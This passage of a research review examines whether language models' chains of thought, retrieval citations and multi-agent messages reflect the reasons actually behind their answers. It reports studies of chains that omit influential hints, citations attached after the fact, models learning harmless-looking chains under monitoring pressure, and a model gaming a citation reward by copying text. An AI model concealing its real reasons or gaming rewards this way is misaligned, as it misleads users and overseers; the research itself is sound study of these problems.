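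Even a clean result shows only that the chain of thought influences the answer. Suppose a model has no reason to pick option C, invents a persuasive argument for it, and then uses that argument when it answers. Corrupting the argument may well change the answer, so the chain would pass the test even though the argument was invented.

### Finding when the model settled on an answer

Neither of these tests shows when in the chain the answer became fixed. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, cut chains off at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer from what came before each cut. They compared three predictors:

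- A probe read the activations. The researchers trained it on chains of varying length to predict which of four options the model would finally choose.
- In forced answering, the model itself had to choose an option immediately, without the rest of its chain.
- A monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which option the chain had committed to, or "N/A" if it had not committed.

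Boppana and colleagues call a chain of thought performative if the probe can already predict the model's answer while the text still looks undecided to the monitor. One multiple-choice question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer more than 90% confidence before the model had written a word. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change.

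To measure this over many questions, the researchers plotted each predictor's accuracy against position in the chain and compared how steeply the curves rose. The score is large when the slopes differ, as when the probe's accuracy starts high and stays flat while the monitor's climbs, and near zero when both climb together. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU, where many questions need only recall, and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. On MMLU, the final answer was also easier to decode at the start of the chain in larger models of the DeepSeek-R1 family than in smaller ones.

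Much of the text on easy questions appears unnecessary. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of the original performance on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens.

The word "performative" suggests a pretence, which the measurements don't establish. A probe that predicts the final answer shows that the activations carry information about it, but the model might still need to check that information. Forced answering is better evidence, because the model itself produces the answer early, but a person with a strong first guess could do the same and then honestly work through the alternatives. The monitor's rules also widen the gap, since it returns "N/A" until the text commits to an option. Boppana and colleagues attribute the late commitment largely to training that rewards correct answers but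 not stating the conclusion early.

A low score doesn't show that the reasons in the chain are the ones the model used, either. It shows only that the text and the activations converge on the answer at about the same pace. A model could score near zero even if it used a planted hint halfway through and presented it as physics reasoning.

Evidence is mixed on whether a model is really uncertain when it appears to change its mind. Boppana and colleagues looked at backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations in R1's MMLU chains. These made up 2.0% of steps in the 215 of 522 chains where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, and 4.5% in the others. They conclude that such passages reflect real uncertainty, and write in their abstract that the passages occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's confidence shifts a lot. The difference between 2.0% and 4.5% is too small to support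 "almost exclusively". The passages also didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction, and the pattern varied with the model, the dataset and the size of the time window.

### Whether an unmentioned hint makes a chain unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava accept that chains often omit hints. In their tests of three small models from Meta and Google, at least 80% of the chains behind hinted answers did not mention the hint. But they deny that this omission makes the chains unfaithful, and they ran other tests on the same chains.

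One test replaced the whole chain with three dots. If the model then abandoned the hinted answer, the chain had been helping to produce it. In many settings, more than 20% of the chains that omitted the hint passed, and for one model 60% did. Another test trained the model to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. At least half of the eligible chains from Llama-3.2-3B passed. However, a chain passed if forgetting at least one of its steps changed the answer the model gave without writing a chain. The test therefore shows that the model uses the knowledge mentioned in the step, but not that writing the step down affected the answer.

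Their best evidence separates two routes from the hint to the answer. Let x be the question and c the chain the model writes for it, and let x_h and c_h be the question with the hint and the chain written under its influence. If p_h is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)]$$

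Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with no hint. Adding the hint but keeping the chain written without it raises the probability to 40%, a direct effect of 30 points. Removing the hint but using the chain written with it gives 35%, an indirect effect of 25 points that can only have come through the text. For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect clearly different from zero in all three small models and on all three sets of questions, even though the chains never mentioned the professor. When the hint was an answer key in the metadata, the direct effect was generally larger than the indirect one.

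The experiment therefore shows that these chains influenced the answers rather than being added after a decision, but it doesn't rule out concealment. A chain can carry a hint's influence by arguing for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. That argument affects the model's answer and may also persuade a human reader.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a model often would mention the hint if it had more room. They sampled 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. If n chains follow the hint and c of them mention it, this is

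$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

For Google's gemma-3-4b and the professor hint, the figure came close to 90% with 16 chains. The researchers take the steady rise with k as a sign that the chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. However, the formula's result can never fall as k grows. If 10 of 100 chains mention the hint, the same chains give a result of 10% for k = 1 and about 84% for k = 16. The experiment also gave the model more attempts rather than more space in each, and a user normally reads only one chain.

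The judge's errors add to the doubt. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%, so most of the mentions it reported were not there and it missed most of the real ones. Agreement can be high despite these errors because mentions are rare, and a judge that always answered "no mention" would usually be right. Zaman and Srivastava reran the dots and forgetting tests on chains that lacked even the words of the hint, and those findings held. But when the judge checks sixteen chains, it has sixteen chances to report a mention that is not there.

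Barez and colleagues reply briefly that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, but that any notable amount of it is still a dangerous risk. Their definition of faithfulness gives them a stronger reply, because it includes completeness. Zaman and Srivastava treat completeness as a separate matter, so the two groups disagree partly about what "faithfulness" means. The remaining question is whether a summary may leave out a detail like the hint. Zaman and Srivastava propose that an account is detailed enough if an observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction. Omitting the hint matters by this standard too. An argument for option C lets an observer predict C, but it would also lead her to predict C when the hint is removed, which would be wrong because the test includes only cases where the model answers differently without it.

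### Steps that look important and steps that are

People who read a chain to understand an answer have to decide which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text allows this. They took chains from small Qwen3 models on maths problems, and at every step they had the model continue 50 times from that point. The share of continuations that reach the original final answer estimates how likely that answer is at that stage. The importance of a step is the change it makes:

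$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Here V is the probability of the original answer given the text s so far, and Q is the same probability after step a is added. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it changes the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences of self-doubt that look equally important. The first suggested that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and had no effect. The second questioned the coordinates of point A, which led it to a sign error and raised the probability of the eventual answer from about 52% to about 94%.

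In the main test, only about 2% of steps were consequential, and language models asked to find them did poorly. Du and colleagues scored how well each judge ranked the consequential steps above the rest. They estimated each step's importance from 50 samples, so even a perfect judge would score below 1. They calculated a ceiling to allow for this, and the best untrained judge scored one-ninth of it. All the judges were language models, so the study doesn't directly measure how well people would do.

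Training helped the judges mainly on chains that ended in a wrong answer. Trained judges scored 0.28 to 0.30 on these, about half the ceiling, but 0.065 to 0.10 on chains that ended in a correct answer, where the ceiling was at least 0.51. One reason may be that the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the last one, where the model announces an answer, and this step is easy to spot. In correct solutions, the text seems to hold little usable information about which step was consequential.

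A step with no measured importance can still be logically necessary. If a model always works out part of a formula correctly, writing that part down won't change the odds of the final answer, even though the answer depends on it. The measure identifies steps that change those odds, and a faithful chain on an easy problem may have none.

Du and colleagues also applied the measure to a hint test, with 100 moral dilemmas and one Qwen3 model. At least one consequential step appeared in 58% of the chains without a hint but in only 15% of those with one, because the hint made the answer nearly certain from the start. Even most of the steps that mentioned the hint changed nothing. A chain can therefore pass a hint test by mentioning the hint and still contain pages of reasoning that did not affect the answer.

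### Hard tasks, monitors and the comparison with people

The case for trusting chains of thought is strongest on hard tasks. Some researchers hold that when a problem is too difficult to solve in one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results, so the text is part of the computation. The low scores on GPQA-Diamond fit this view, as do Du and colleagues' results on AIME, a demanding maths competition, where almost every chain from models in non-thinking mode had a consequential step.

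Barez and colleagues largely accept the point and conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task. They also note that in some experiments, meaningless filler tokens such as dots improved performance, and models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. Some of the benefit of a long chain may therefore come from the extra computation rather than the meaning of the words, so a model can need the tokens even if the sentences are not true.

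Others argue that even an unfaithful chain can be informative enough for the purpose at hand. METR, which evaluates AI systems, took this position in 2025. Du and colleagues cite Sydney Von Arx's work from that year and a paper by Emmons and colleagues for the observation that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Someone monitoring a model for sabotage needs to see only enough of its plan to raise an alarm, not a full account of its computation. Barez and colleagues agree that chains are useful for such monitoring, but warn that models can learn to write harmless-looking chains when training penalises suspicious ones. A chain that is adequate for monitoring may still be inadequate as an explanation, because detecting a bad plan takes less information than explaining an ordinary answer.

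The remaining objection is that faithfulness is too strict a standard, because people rationalise too. Of the three replies by Barez and colleagues described earlier, the reply about outside evidence is the most persuasive, because many of the systems in their survey present the chain of thought with nothing to check it against. Their reply about inspecting activations is weaker for now, since they concede that the detailed methods scale poorly and the less demanding ones give only coarse or correlational results.

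An example from Barez and colleagues shows what a laxer standard would miss. A model copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification helps a doctor check that diagnosis, but she cannot tell from it that the model will misdiagnose a patient who merely resembles the earlier cases.

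## How retrieval systems cite sources they did not use

A citation, unlike a chain of thought, points to a document outside the model. Experiments show that a model may cite a passage just because it contains the right words, though readers tend to assume the statement came from that document. Many products also cite pages that don't support the statement at all.

### Faults along the pipeline

Suppose a user asks, "Who plays Joker in Batman: The Dark Knight?" The developers have already cut a collection of documents into short passages and stored them, usually as vectors. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system turns the question into a vector too and fetches the passages that match it. The system ranks these passages and adds the best few to the prompt. The model then writes an answer with citations.

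The search can miss the right source. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. According to Fortune (2025), the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly; Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94%. The Columbia Journalism Review adds that tools cited syndicated or copied versions of articles instead of the originals.

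Ranking can lose a source that the search found, and users of commercial products rarely learn the ranking rules. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, fetched 30 passages for each question, re-ranked them and passed on the top five, so a source in sixth place never reached the model. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for systems of this kind.)

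Even with the right passage in the prompt, a model can answer from what it memorised in training or make a claim that goes beyond the passage. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) has examples from six systems that had to judge whether anyone had already studied a research question. In one comparison, the researchers gave the systems the relevant papers, so a bad search could not explain the errors. The systems claimed 38 times that a supplied paper nearly matched the question, and independent checks rejected 26 of those claims (68%). The sample is small, and the margin of error for that percentage runs from 38% to 100%.

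A model can invent the reference itself. If it writes out web addresses, it can produce a plausible one that never existed, which is harder to spot than a citation to passage 9 when the prompt held only five passages. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten models and agents. It counted a link as hallucinated if the link was dead and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had never saved the page. Between 3.0% and 13.3% of links met this definition, depending on the system. Some of these may have led to real pages that the archive missed. But for four of OpenAI's search models, the archive had no copy of any page behind a dead link, which suggests that those models were making up addresses instead of copying them from search results.

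Rao and colleagues also report that deep-research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, hallucinate 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that do a simple search. The difference comes from Google's Gemini agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links and hallucinated 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent hallucinated 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

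A retrieval system can attach a citation to an answer it has already written. Some systems do this openly, by running a second search for passages that fit the finished text. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design. Other systems have the model write citations along with the answer, but these are not guaranteed to reflect what the model used.

### A correct citation that was not the source

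A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the statement causally depended on that passage. Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" It retrieves one document that gives Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife, then answers "Berlin" and cites both.

If the model took the answer from the first document, that citation is correct and faithful. If it produced the answer from its training and then found a document that supported it, the citation is still correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The night-life citation is incorrect, because the document mentions Berlin without stating that it is the capital. A reader can find that error by opening the document, but she can't tell whether the first citation is faithful, because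 the text is the same either way.

In Wallat and colleagues' formal definition, a citation of document *a* for statement *s* is faithful if *a* was retrieved, supports *s*, and had a causal effect on *s*. The second condition makes every faithful citation correct by definition. It seems better to keep correctness and faithfulness separate, as with the false but faithful explanations earlier, because a model can misread a passage that it did use.

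A causal definition suggests two tests. If someone changes the relevant fact in a cited document, the model should change its statement or find other grounds for it. If someone adds irrelevant text elsewhere and the answer stays the same, the citation should too.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues based an experiment on the second of these expectations. They took short phrases that Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from Cohere, had written with a citation, appended each phrase to another document, and ran the question again. When they added the phrase to a relevant document that the model had not cited, the model cited that document in 57% of cases. The rate was 55% for documents already cited for something else and 12% for random documents. These rates cover only the runs in which the old phrase reappeared in the new answer, about two thirds of the total.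 The experiment also had no control to show how often the model would have cited the document without the added phrase.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added one in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. Their base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 7 billion parameters. It received five passages per question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. The test then took three steps:

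1. Take a cited sentence from the answer and pick the four consecutive words with the most letters.
2. Append those words to a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence, and leave everything else in the prompt unchanged.
3. Run the model again, find the sentence that best matches the original, and check whether it now cites the altered passage.

When asked about the Joker, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays him and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, which otherwise never mentions the actor or the film, and ran the model again. It gave essentially the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

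To find out how much of such movement the planted words cause, Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate without them:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

On Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries, the model cited the chosen passage for 52 of 371 sentences when four words were planted in the prompt, and for none without them. The attributable rate is therefore 14.0 percentage points. The control rate had to be zero because removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the experimenters had chosen a passage that the original answer did not cite for that sentence.

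The control matters more when the words are planted in a passage that the model already cites for another sentence. With the planted words, 58 of 69 answers (84.1%) cite that passage somewhere. Without them, all 69 do, because the experimenters selected them that way. The rate attributable to the planted words is therefore 84.1 − 100, or −15.9 points, so the high raw rate reflects the selection of passages and is not evidence of rampant post-rationalization. The specific sentence that matches the planted words cites the passage in 9 of 69 answers when the words are planted and in none when they are not, a rise of 13.0 points, but the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

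The missing control doesn't explain why Command R+ moved its citations to relevant but uncited documents four times as often as the smaller model did. The difference in models, the choice of phrases and the restriction to answers that repeated those phrases may all matter. Command R+ could also cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered document and keep the original. Khan and Bhuyan's model had to drop its first citation to cite the altered document, so their test was harder to fail.

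Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions answered from Wikipedia. That fits two of their three Wikipedia sets, NQ (14.0%) and HAGRID (14.8%), but the rate on QAMPARI was 9.1%. On RAGTruth, which uses other web text, it was 2.9%. Whether a moved citation is unfaithful is also open to doubt. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the claim's words after the planting. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing that passage could be following the prompt, but they did not read a sample of cases by hand to see how often this applies.

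The test can also miss unfaithful citations. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital may cite the best-fitting document every time, even when another document contains a few matching words. It would pass without having used the document it cites. The rate therefore measures how easily matching words can redirect a citation, not the share of answers that came from memory.

### How one model decides to cite

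Evidence from a model's activations fits the idea that citations follow matching words. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each simple question twice, once with a document such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and once with a similar sentence that didn't help. They then copied activations from one run into the other and measured how far this moved the model towards opening a citation bracket or ending the sentence.

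One influential position was the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is the same in both runs, yet replacing the activation at that word could restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model marks the name as one that also occurs in the document, and that later layers use this mark to determine whether to cite. The activation at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences. Amplifying the components that favour citing made the model supply more than 90% of the citations it had previously omitted, with almost no effect on the accuracy of its answers. Citing therefore seems partly separate from producing the answer.

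Their comparison can't show how shallow that decision is, because the helpful document both names the entity in the question and answers the question, while the unhelpful one does neither. Testing a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would show whether the model responds to the name alone. Amplifying the components also did little for harder questions that required citing several documents, raising the share of answers with exactly the right citations from 0.1% to 2.4%.

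### Training on correct answers leaves citations unchanged

Developers now train search agents by reinforcement learning, with a reward when the final answer matches a reference, so an agent gets the full reward for a right answer even if it cites the wrong source. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents that other groups had trained this way from the same Qwen model, so they could compare each agent with the original model. The table shows the attributable rate, in percentage points, when the planted text was inserted into a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited.

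| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents showed a detectable improvement over the base model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3.0 points worse. R-Search also did worse on the other three sets, but under a stricter version of the test, no difference was significant.

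The study could reliably detect changes of about 7 points, which is half the base model's rate on NQ, so it could have missed a smaller but useful improvement there. All four models have only 7 billion parameters. They also received fixed passages and could not search, although the agents had learned to search over several turns and may cite differently when they find the sources themselves. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the NQ questions, against 30% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the agents trained on retrieval data that the base model was not trained on.

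### Audits of products

Audits of deployed systems usually test correctness, because that requires only the answer and its sources. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine public search and deep-research configurations, split each answer into statements, and had GPT-5 judge which listed sources supported each statement. The unsupported share is the fraction of relevant statements that no listed source supports. Citation accuracy is the fraction of citations that point to a source supporting the statement. In the paper's example, one of six relevant statements is unsupported and four of seven citations are accurate, giving scores of 1/6 and 4/7.

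| Configuration, August 2025 | Relevant statements without support | Citations that support the statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The figures differ greatly between products, but some look unreliable. An accurate citation implies a supported statement, so if 97.5% of Perplexity's relevant statements have no support, nearly all of its accurate citations must belong to statements that the audit classed as irrelevant, such as introductions, which would be strange. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in their table and 40.3% in their text. GPT-5's judgements of support correlated at only 0.62 with those of human annotators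 on 100 cases.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) is a medical audit of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. An automatic checker found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 statements that it could compare with a cited page. The checker was stricter than human coders, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%, with an uncertainty range of 45.3% to 68.6%. Another 4,996 factual statements, about a fifth of all the text units in the summaries, had no citation.

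A model hasn't necessarily invented a claim that the cited page doesn't support. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) looked for support beyond the citation next to each claim. It found support for a substantial share of claims on pages cited elsewhere in the answer, and for others on pages that the search returned but the answer never cited. Some of these claims may well have come from a source that the user never sees. Others may have come from the model's memory and merely agree with a search result. Comparing the texts isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

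Some audits find less unsupported text. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, cites a study by Xu and colleagues that classed only about 11% of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported. Audits differ in the products and questions they test, and also in how they check support. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), which measures whether passages support claims despite the word "faithfulness" in its title, warns that checking only the beginning of a passage inflates the unsupported rate severalfold. Its checker also did much better on artificial errors than on real ones. At the same threshold, it caught 90% of citations to deliberately mismatched passages but only 37% of the claims that people had labelled unsupported.

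That warning applies to *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of three open models on unsolved biomedical questions. A language model judged that, of 4,649 citations to real papers or trials, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% did not. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it would have missed support in the body of a paper. A second judge put the share that did not support the claim at 10.6%.

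A statement supported by its cited source can still be false if the source is unreliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to source reliability.

### Removing passages to find the real source

A direct way to learn whether a passage mattered is to take it out. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, compute how probable a statement *r* is when the model sees only the cited sentences *E*, and how probable it is when the model sees the whole context *C* without them:

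$$\text{score} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.30 when it sees only the cited sentences and 0.05 when it sees everything else. The score is the log of their ratio, log 6 or about 1.8, and the cited sentences clearly matter. If the model learned the statement in training, it may assign nearly the same probability in both cases, and the score will be near zero.

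Chuang and colleagues sampled ten candidate citations for each statement and kept the one that scored highest for causal influence. They also trained the model to prefer such citations. With both steps, an 8-billion-parameter model's average citation F1 across five tasks rose from 73.8 to 79.1. F1 combines how fully the cited sentences support each statement with how many of them are relevant. GPT-4o graded the citations by comparing texts, so the gain shows better correctness. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the final citations have more causal influence.

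The system chooses among candidates this way after the model has written the answer, an arrangement that Wallat and colleagues call unfaithful by design. That label seems too broad, because a system can attach a citation afterwards and still identify the passage that influenced the statement, if it tests for influence and not just resemblance.

Removing a cited passage to test whether the model used it has the same weakness as deleting steps from a chain of thought. If two passages contain the same fact, removing the cited one may not change the answer even if the model relied on it. Removing combinations of passages helps but takes more computation. A related method, ContextCite, deletes random parts of the context, and Chuang and colleagues ran it with up to 256 deletions.

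### Quoting first and rewarding support

A system can also make the model restate the evidence before it answers. *REFACT* (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models on examples in which a stronger model repeated the relevant facts, each with an index pointing to its place in the context. This consistently improved the answers, and removing the indices made them worse. If the model quotes the source word for word, a simple text search can also confirm the quotation. But this shows only that the words are in the source. The model may have chosen the quotation to fit an answer it already had, as Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a cosine value to fit the suggested result.

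To reduce invented links, Rao and colleagues let models check the web addresses they cited with a small program and correct the bad ones. The share of links confirmed dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the GPT and Claude models, the program could not classify about a fifth of the links, mostly because sites blocked it or had paywalls. Even a working link may not support the statement it is cited for.

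Developers can reward a model for citing sources that support its answers. In *RSAT* (2026), a model answers questions about tables and cites the cells it relies on. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with all the rewards scored 0.977 for support from the cited cells. Without the reward for support, it scored 0.117, though the quality of its answers stayed about the same. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) has a similar result for medical questions: the fabrication rate was 4.7% with such rewards and 28.5% without them, while accuracy differed by a third of a point. In *MCite-RL* (2026), where the model cites regions of images, removing the citation rewards cut citation precision from 36.05% to 20.56% and answer accuracy from 60.0% to 54.2%. Together with the null result for answer-only training, these results indicate that citations improve when training rewards them.

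A model can earn that pay cheaply, though. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show how, using a reward *R* equal to the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, and s_c and s_a are the support rates for copied sentences and for those the model writes itself, then

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Human labels on one dataset put s_c, the rate for copied sentences, at 98.1% and s_a, the rate for sentences the model writes itself, at 87.8%. At these rates, copying 70% of its sentences instead of 40% raises a model's reward from 91.9% to 95.0%, even though the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

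During training, the share of its words that Qwen3.5-9B copied rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. Its average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of expected answers that its text contained fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. A penalty for copying made it decline 64.5% of the questions. Pham and colleagues then changed the reward to credit only individual sentences that the model wrote itself, that the passages support and that add something beyond the question. Across four models and five sets of questions, the median effect was 38% fewer errors in the model's own sentences and 46% more supported sentences.

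The need for a citation reward may also vary over the course of training. In *DR Tulu* (2025), switching off the reward halfway through training a deep-research model left the average score about the same, at 61.2 without it and 60.6 with it. But the model had already trained with the reward for 650 steps, and the average covers the general quality of long answers, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model could do without the reward from the start.

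Rewarding a model for citing passages that support its answers improves correctness, but the model can earn the reward by remembering an answer and then finding a passage that agrees. Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test in training, penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the planted words, but they have not tried it. They always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore the last few words of every passage. The training would at least have to vary the position.

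## How reasons get lost between agents

A retrieval system passes text to the model that writes the answer once, but a multi-agent system passes text between agents many times, and each agent may rewrite what it received. The reason for a decision can disappear in the process even if no agent states anything false.

### Following one reason through a system

Suppose a company asks such a system to choose between two suppliers, A and B. A planner splits the task between two workers, one for prices and one for compliance documents. A critic then questions their findings, and a writer produces the recommendation. The compliance worker finds that supplier B's fire-safety certificate has expired, lowers B's rating from 8 to 4 out of 10, and tells the planner why. The planner summarises this for the critic as "B: compliance 4/10, problems with paperwork". The critic concludes that the low rating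 outweighs B's lower price. The writer sees only that conclusion and recommends supplier A as "the more dependable choice".

The expired certificate determined the outcome, but the recommendation doesn't mention it. A buyer who knew about it could ask B for a new certificate and save money.

The recommendation is unfaithful because the certificate still influenced it through the rating of 4, even though the messages no longer mentioned the certificate. If the planner had left out the rating too, the writer might have chosen B for its price. That would probably have been a worse decision, but "B is cheaper" would have explained it faithfully. The explanation suffers when a reason is lost but its influence remains. Researchers have paid much more attention to cases where the influence is lost too and the answer suffers, since a failed task is easier to notice than a missing reason.

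### Ten handovers

If each handover keeps a reason with probability 0.95, and the handovers are independent, the chance that it survives ten of them is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

So an agent that drops only one reason in twenty looks careful, yet a chain of ten such agents loses two reasons in five.

The independence assumption is unrealistic. Agents often run on the same model with similar instructions, so they tend to drop the same things, such as caveats and details about sources. Suppose half of all reasons are prominent enough to survive every handover, and the other half survive each one with probability 0.90. The average per handover is still 0.95, and overall survival after ten handovers rises to about 67%. But each reason in the vulnerable half has only a 35% chance of surviving all ten, and that half may well include the caveats a reader most needs. Survival also depends on how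 the system is set up. A final writer that can read the whole log can recover a reason that an earlier summary left out. A limit on message length can remove several reasons at once.

Measured losses can be much larger than in this calculation. In *RagHarnessDebugger*, Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues (2026) recorded every decision in a system that answers questions about non-disclosure agreements. After a first answer, the system looks for further passages, generates alternative answers and applies an acceptance rule before it replaces the first one. Of the corrections available to the system, 77% never reached the final answer on one set of contracts and 76% on another. The system lost correct answers rather than reasons, and it is a pipeline of models and rules rather than a team of conversing agents. Still, it lost more between finding a correction and giving the final answer than the toy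 chain loses in ten handovers. The final accuracy doesn't show which corrections the system found and then discarded.

### When one agent's error becomes another's evidence

A later agent in a chain can treat an earlier agent's guess as fact. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a retail test in which an assistant looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options. Recounting the options in the tool's response gave a different number. This assistant worked alone, but in a multi-agent system the next agent might receive only the sentence reporting 11 options. It would then have no reason to doubt the number and no way to check it.

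Barke and colleagues labelled 170 failed runs of single-agent and multi-agent systems by hand, and identified in each the first failure from which the system did not recover. In about 52 runs (31%), that failure was an agent misreading a tool's output, three times as many as the 17 (10%) in which an agent added, altered or left out information without grounds. A misreading may also be harder for the next agent to catch, because a genuine tool call appears just before it in the log.

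There is less evidence on how such errors spread from agent to agent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents worked in sequence. The later stages didn't check whether the evidence from the earlier ones had any substance, and the system committed to a confident probability. A weak finding can therefore gain authority as it passes down a chain, but one case isn't enough to judge how often this happens.

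### Agreement that is not evidence

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's reasons and answer again. Readers take agreement at the end as a sign that the answer is right, but it is a weaker sign when the agents didn't reach their answers independently. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If they work independently, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and all three are wrong in 2.7%, so a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. If two of them copy the first, they always agree, and the unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time.

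In another case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer*, agents criticised one another's forecasts, and the pressure to agree suppressed a minority view that was correct. Someone reading only the final consensus would not have learned of the dissent. In a third case, agents seeking consensus anchored on a midpoint. Such a compromise can leave the result with no reasons to support it. For example, if one agent argues for 20% and another for 80%, neither argument supports a final forecast of 50%.

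Agents can also make the same mistake without influencing each other. Dechtiar and colleagues cite evidence that a language model acting as judge tends to share the blind spots of other models from its family, which is also a problem for anyone who adds verifier agents as a remedy.

### What goes wrong, and how often

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) present MAST, the most widely used taxonomy of multi-agent failures. It has 14 failure modes in three groups, and they applied it to 1,642 execution traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. Problems of system design, such as agents repeating steps or losing the conversation history, made up 44% of the failures. Misalignment between agents made up 32%, and poor verification, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result, made up 24%.

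Two of the failure modes directly concern explanations. In 13.2% of the failures, an agent's action didn't match its stated reasoning, so anyone reading its messages would have been misled about what it did. Agents withheld information in only 0.85%. In one such case, a phone agent didn't tell its supervisor what kind of username a login required, the supervisor didn't ask, and the task ended after repeated failed logins.

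The figure of 0.85% may understate how often reasons get lost. MAST records failures of the task, so it would miss the supplier system from the earlier example, which would have completed its task. Labelling information as withheld also requires noticing that one agent had it and another needed it. This is hard in a long trace, and a language model assigned most of the labels.

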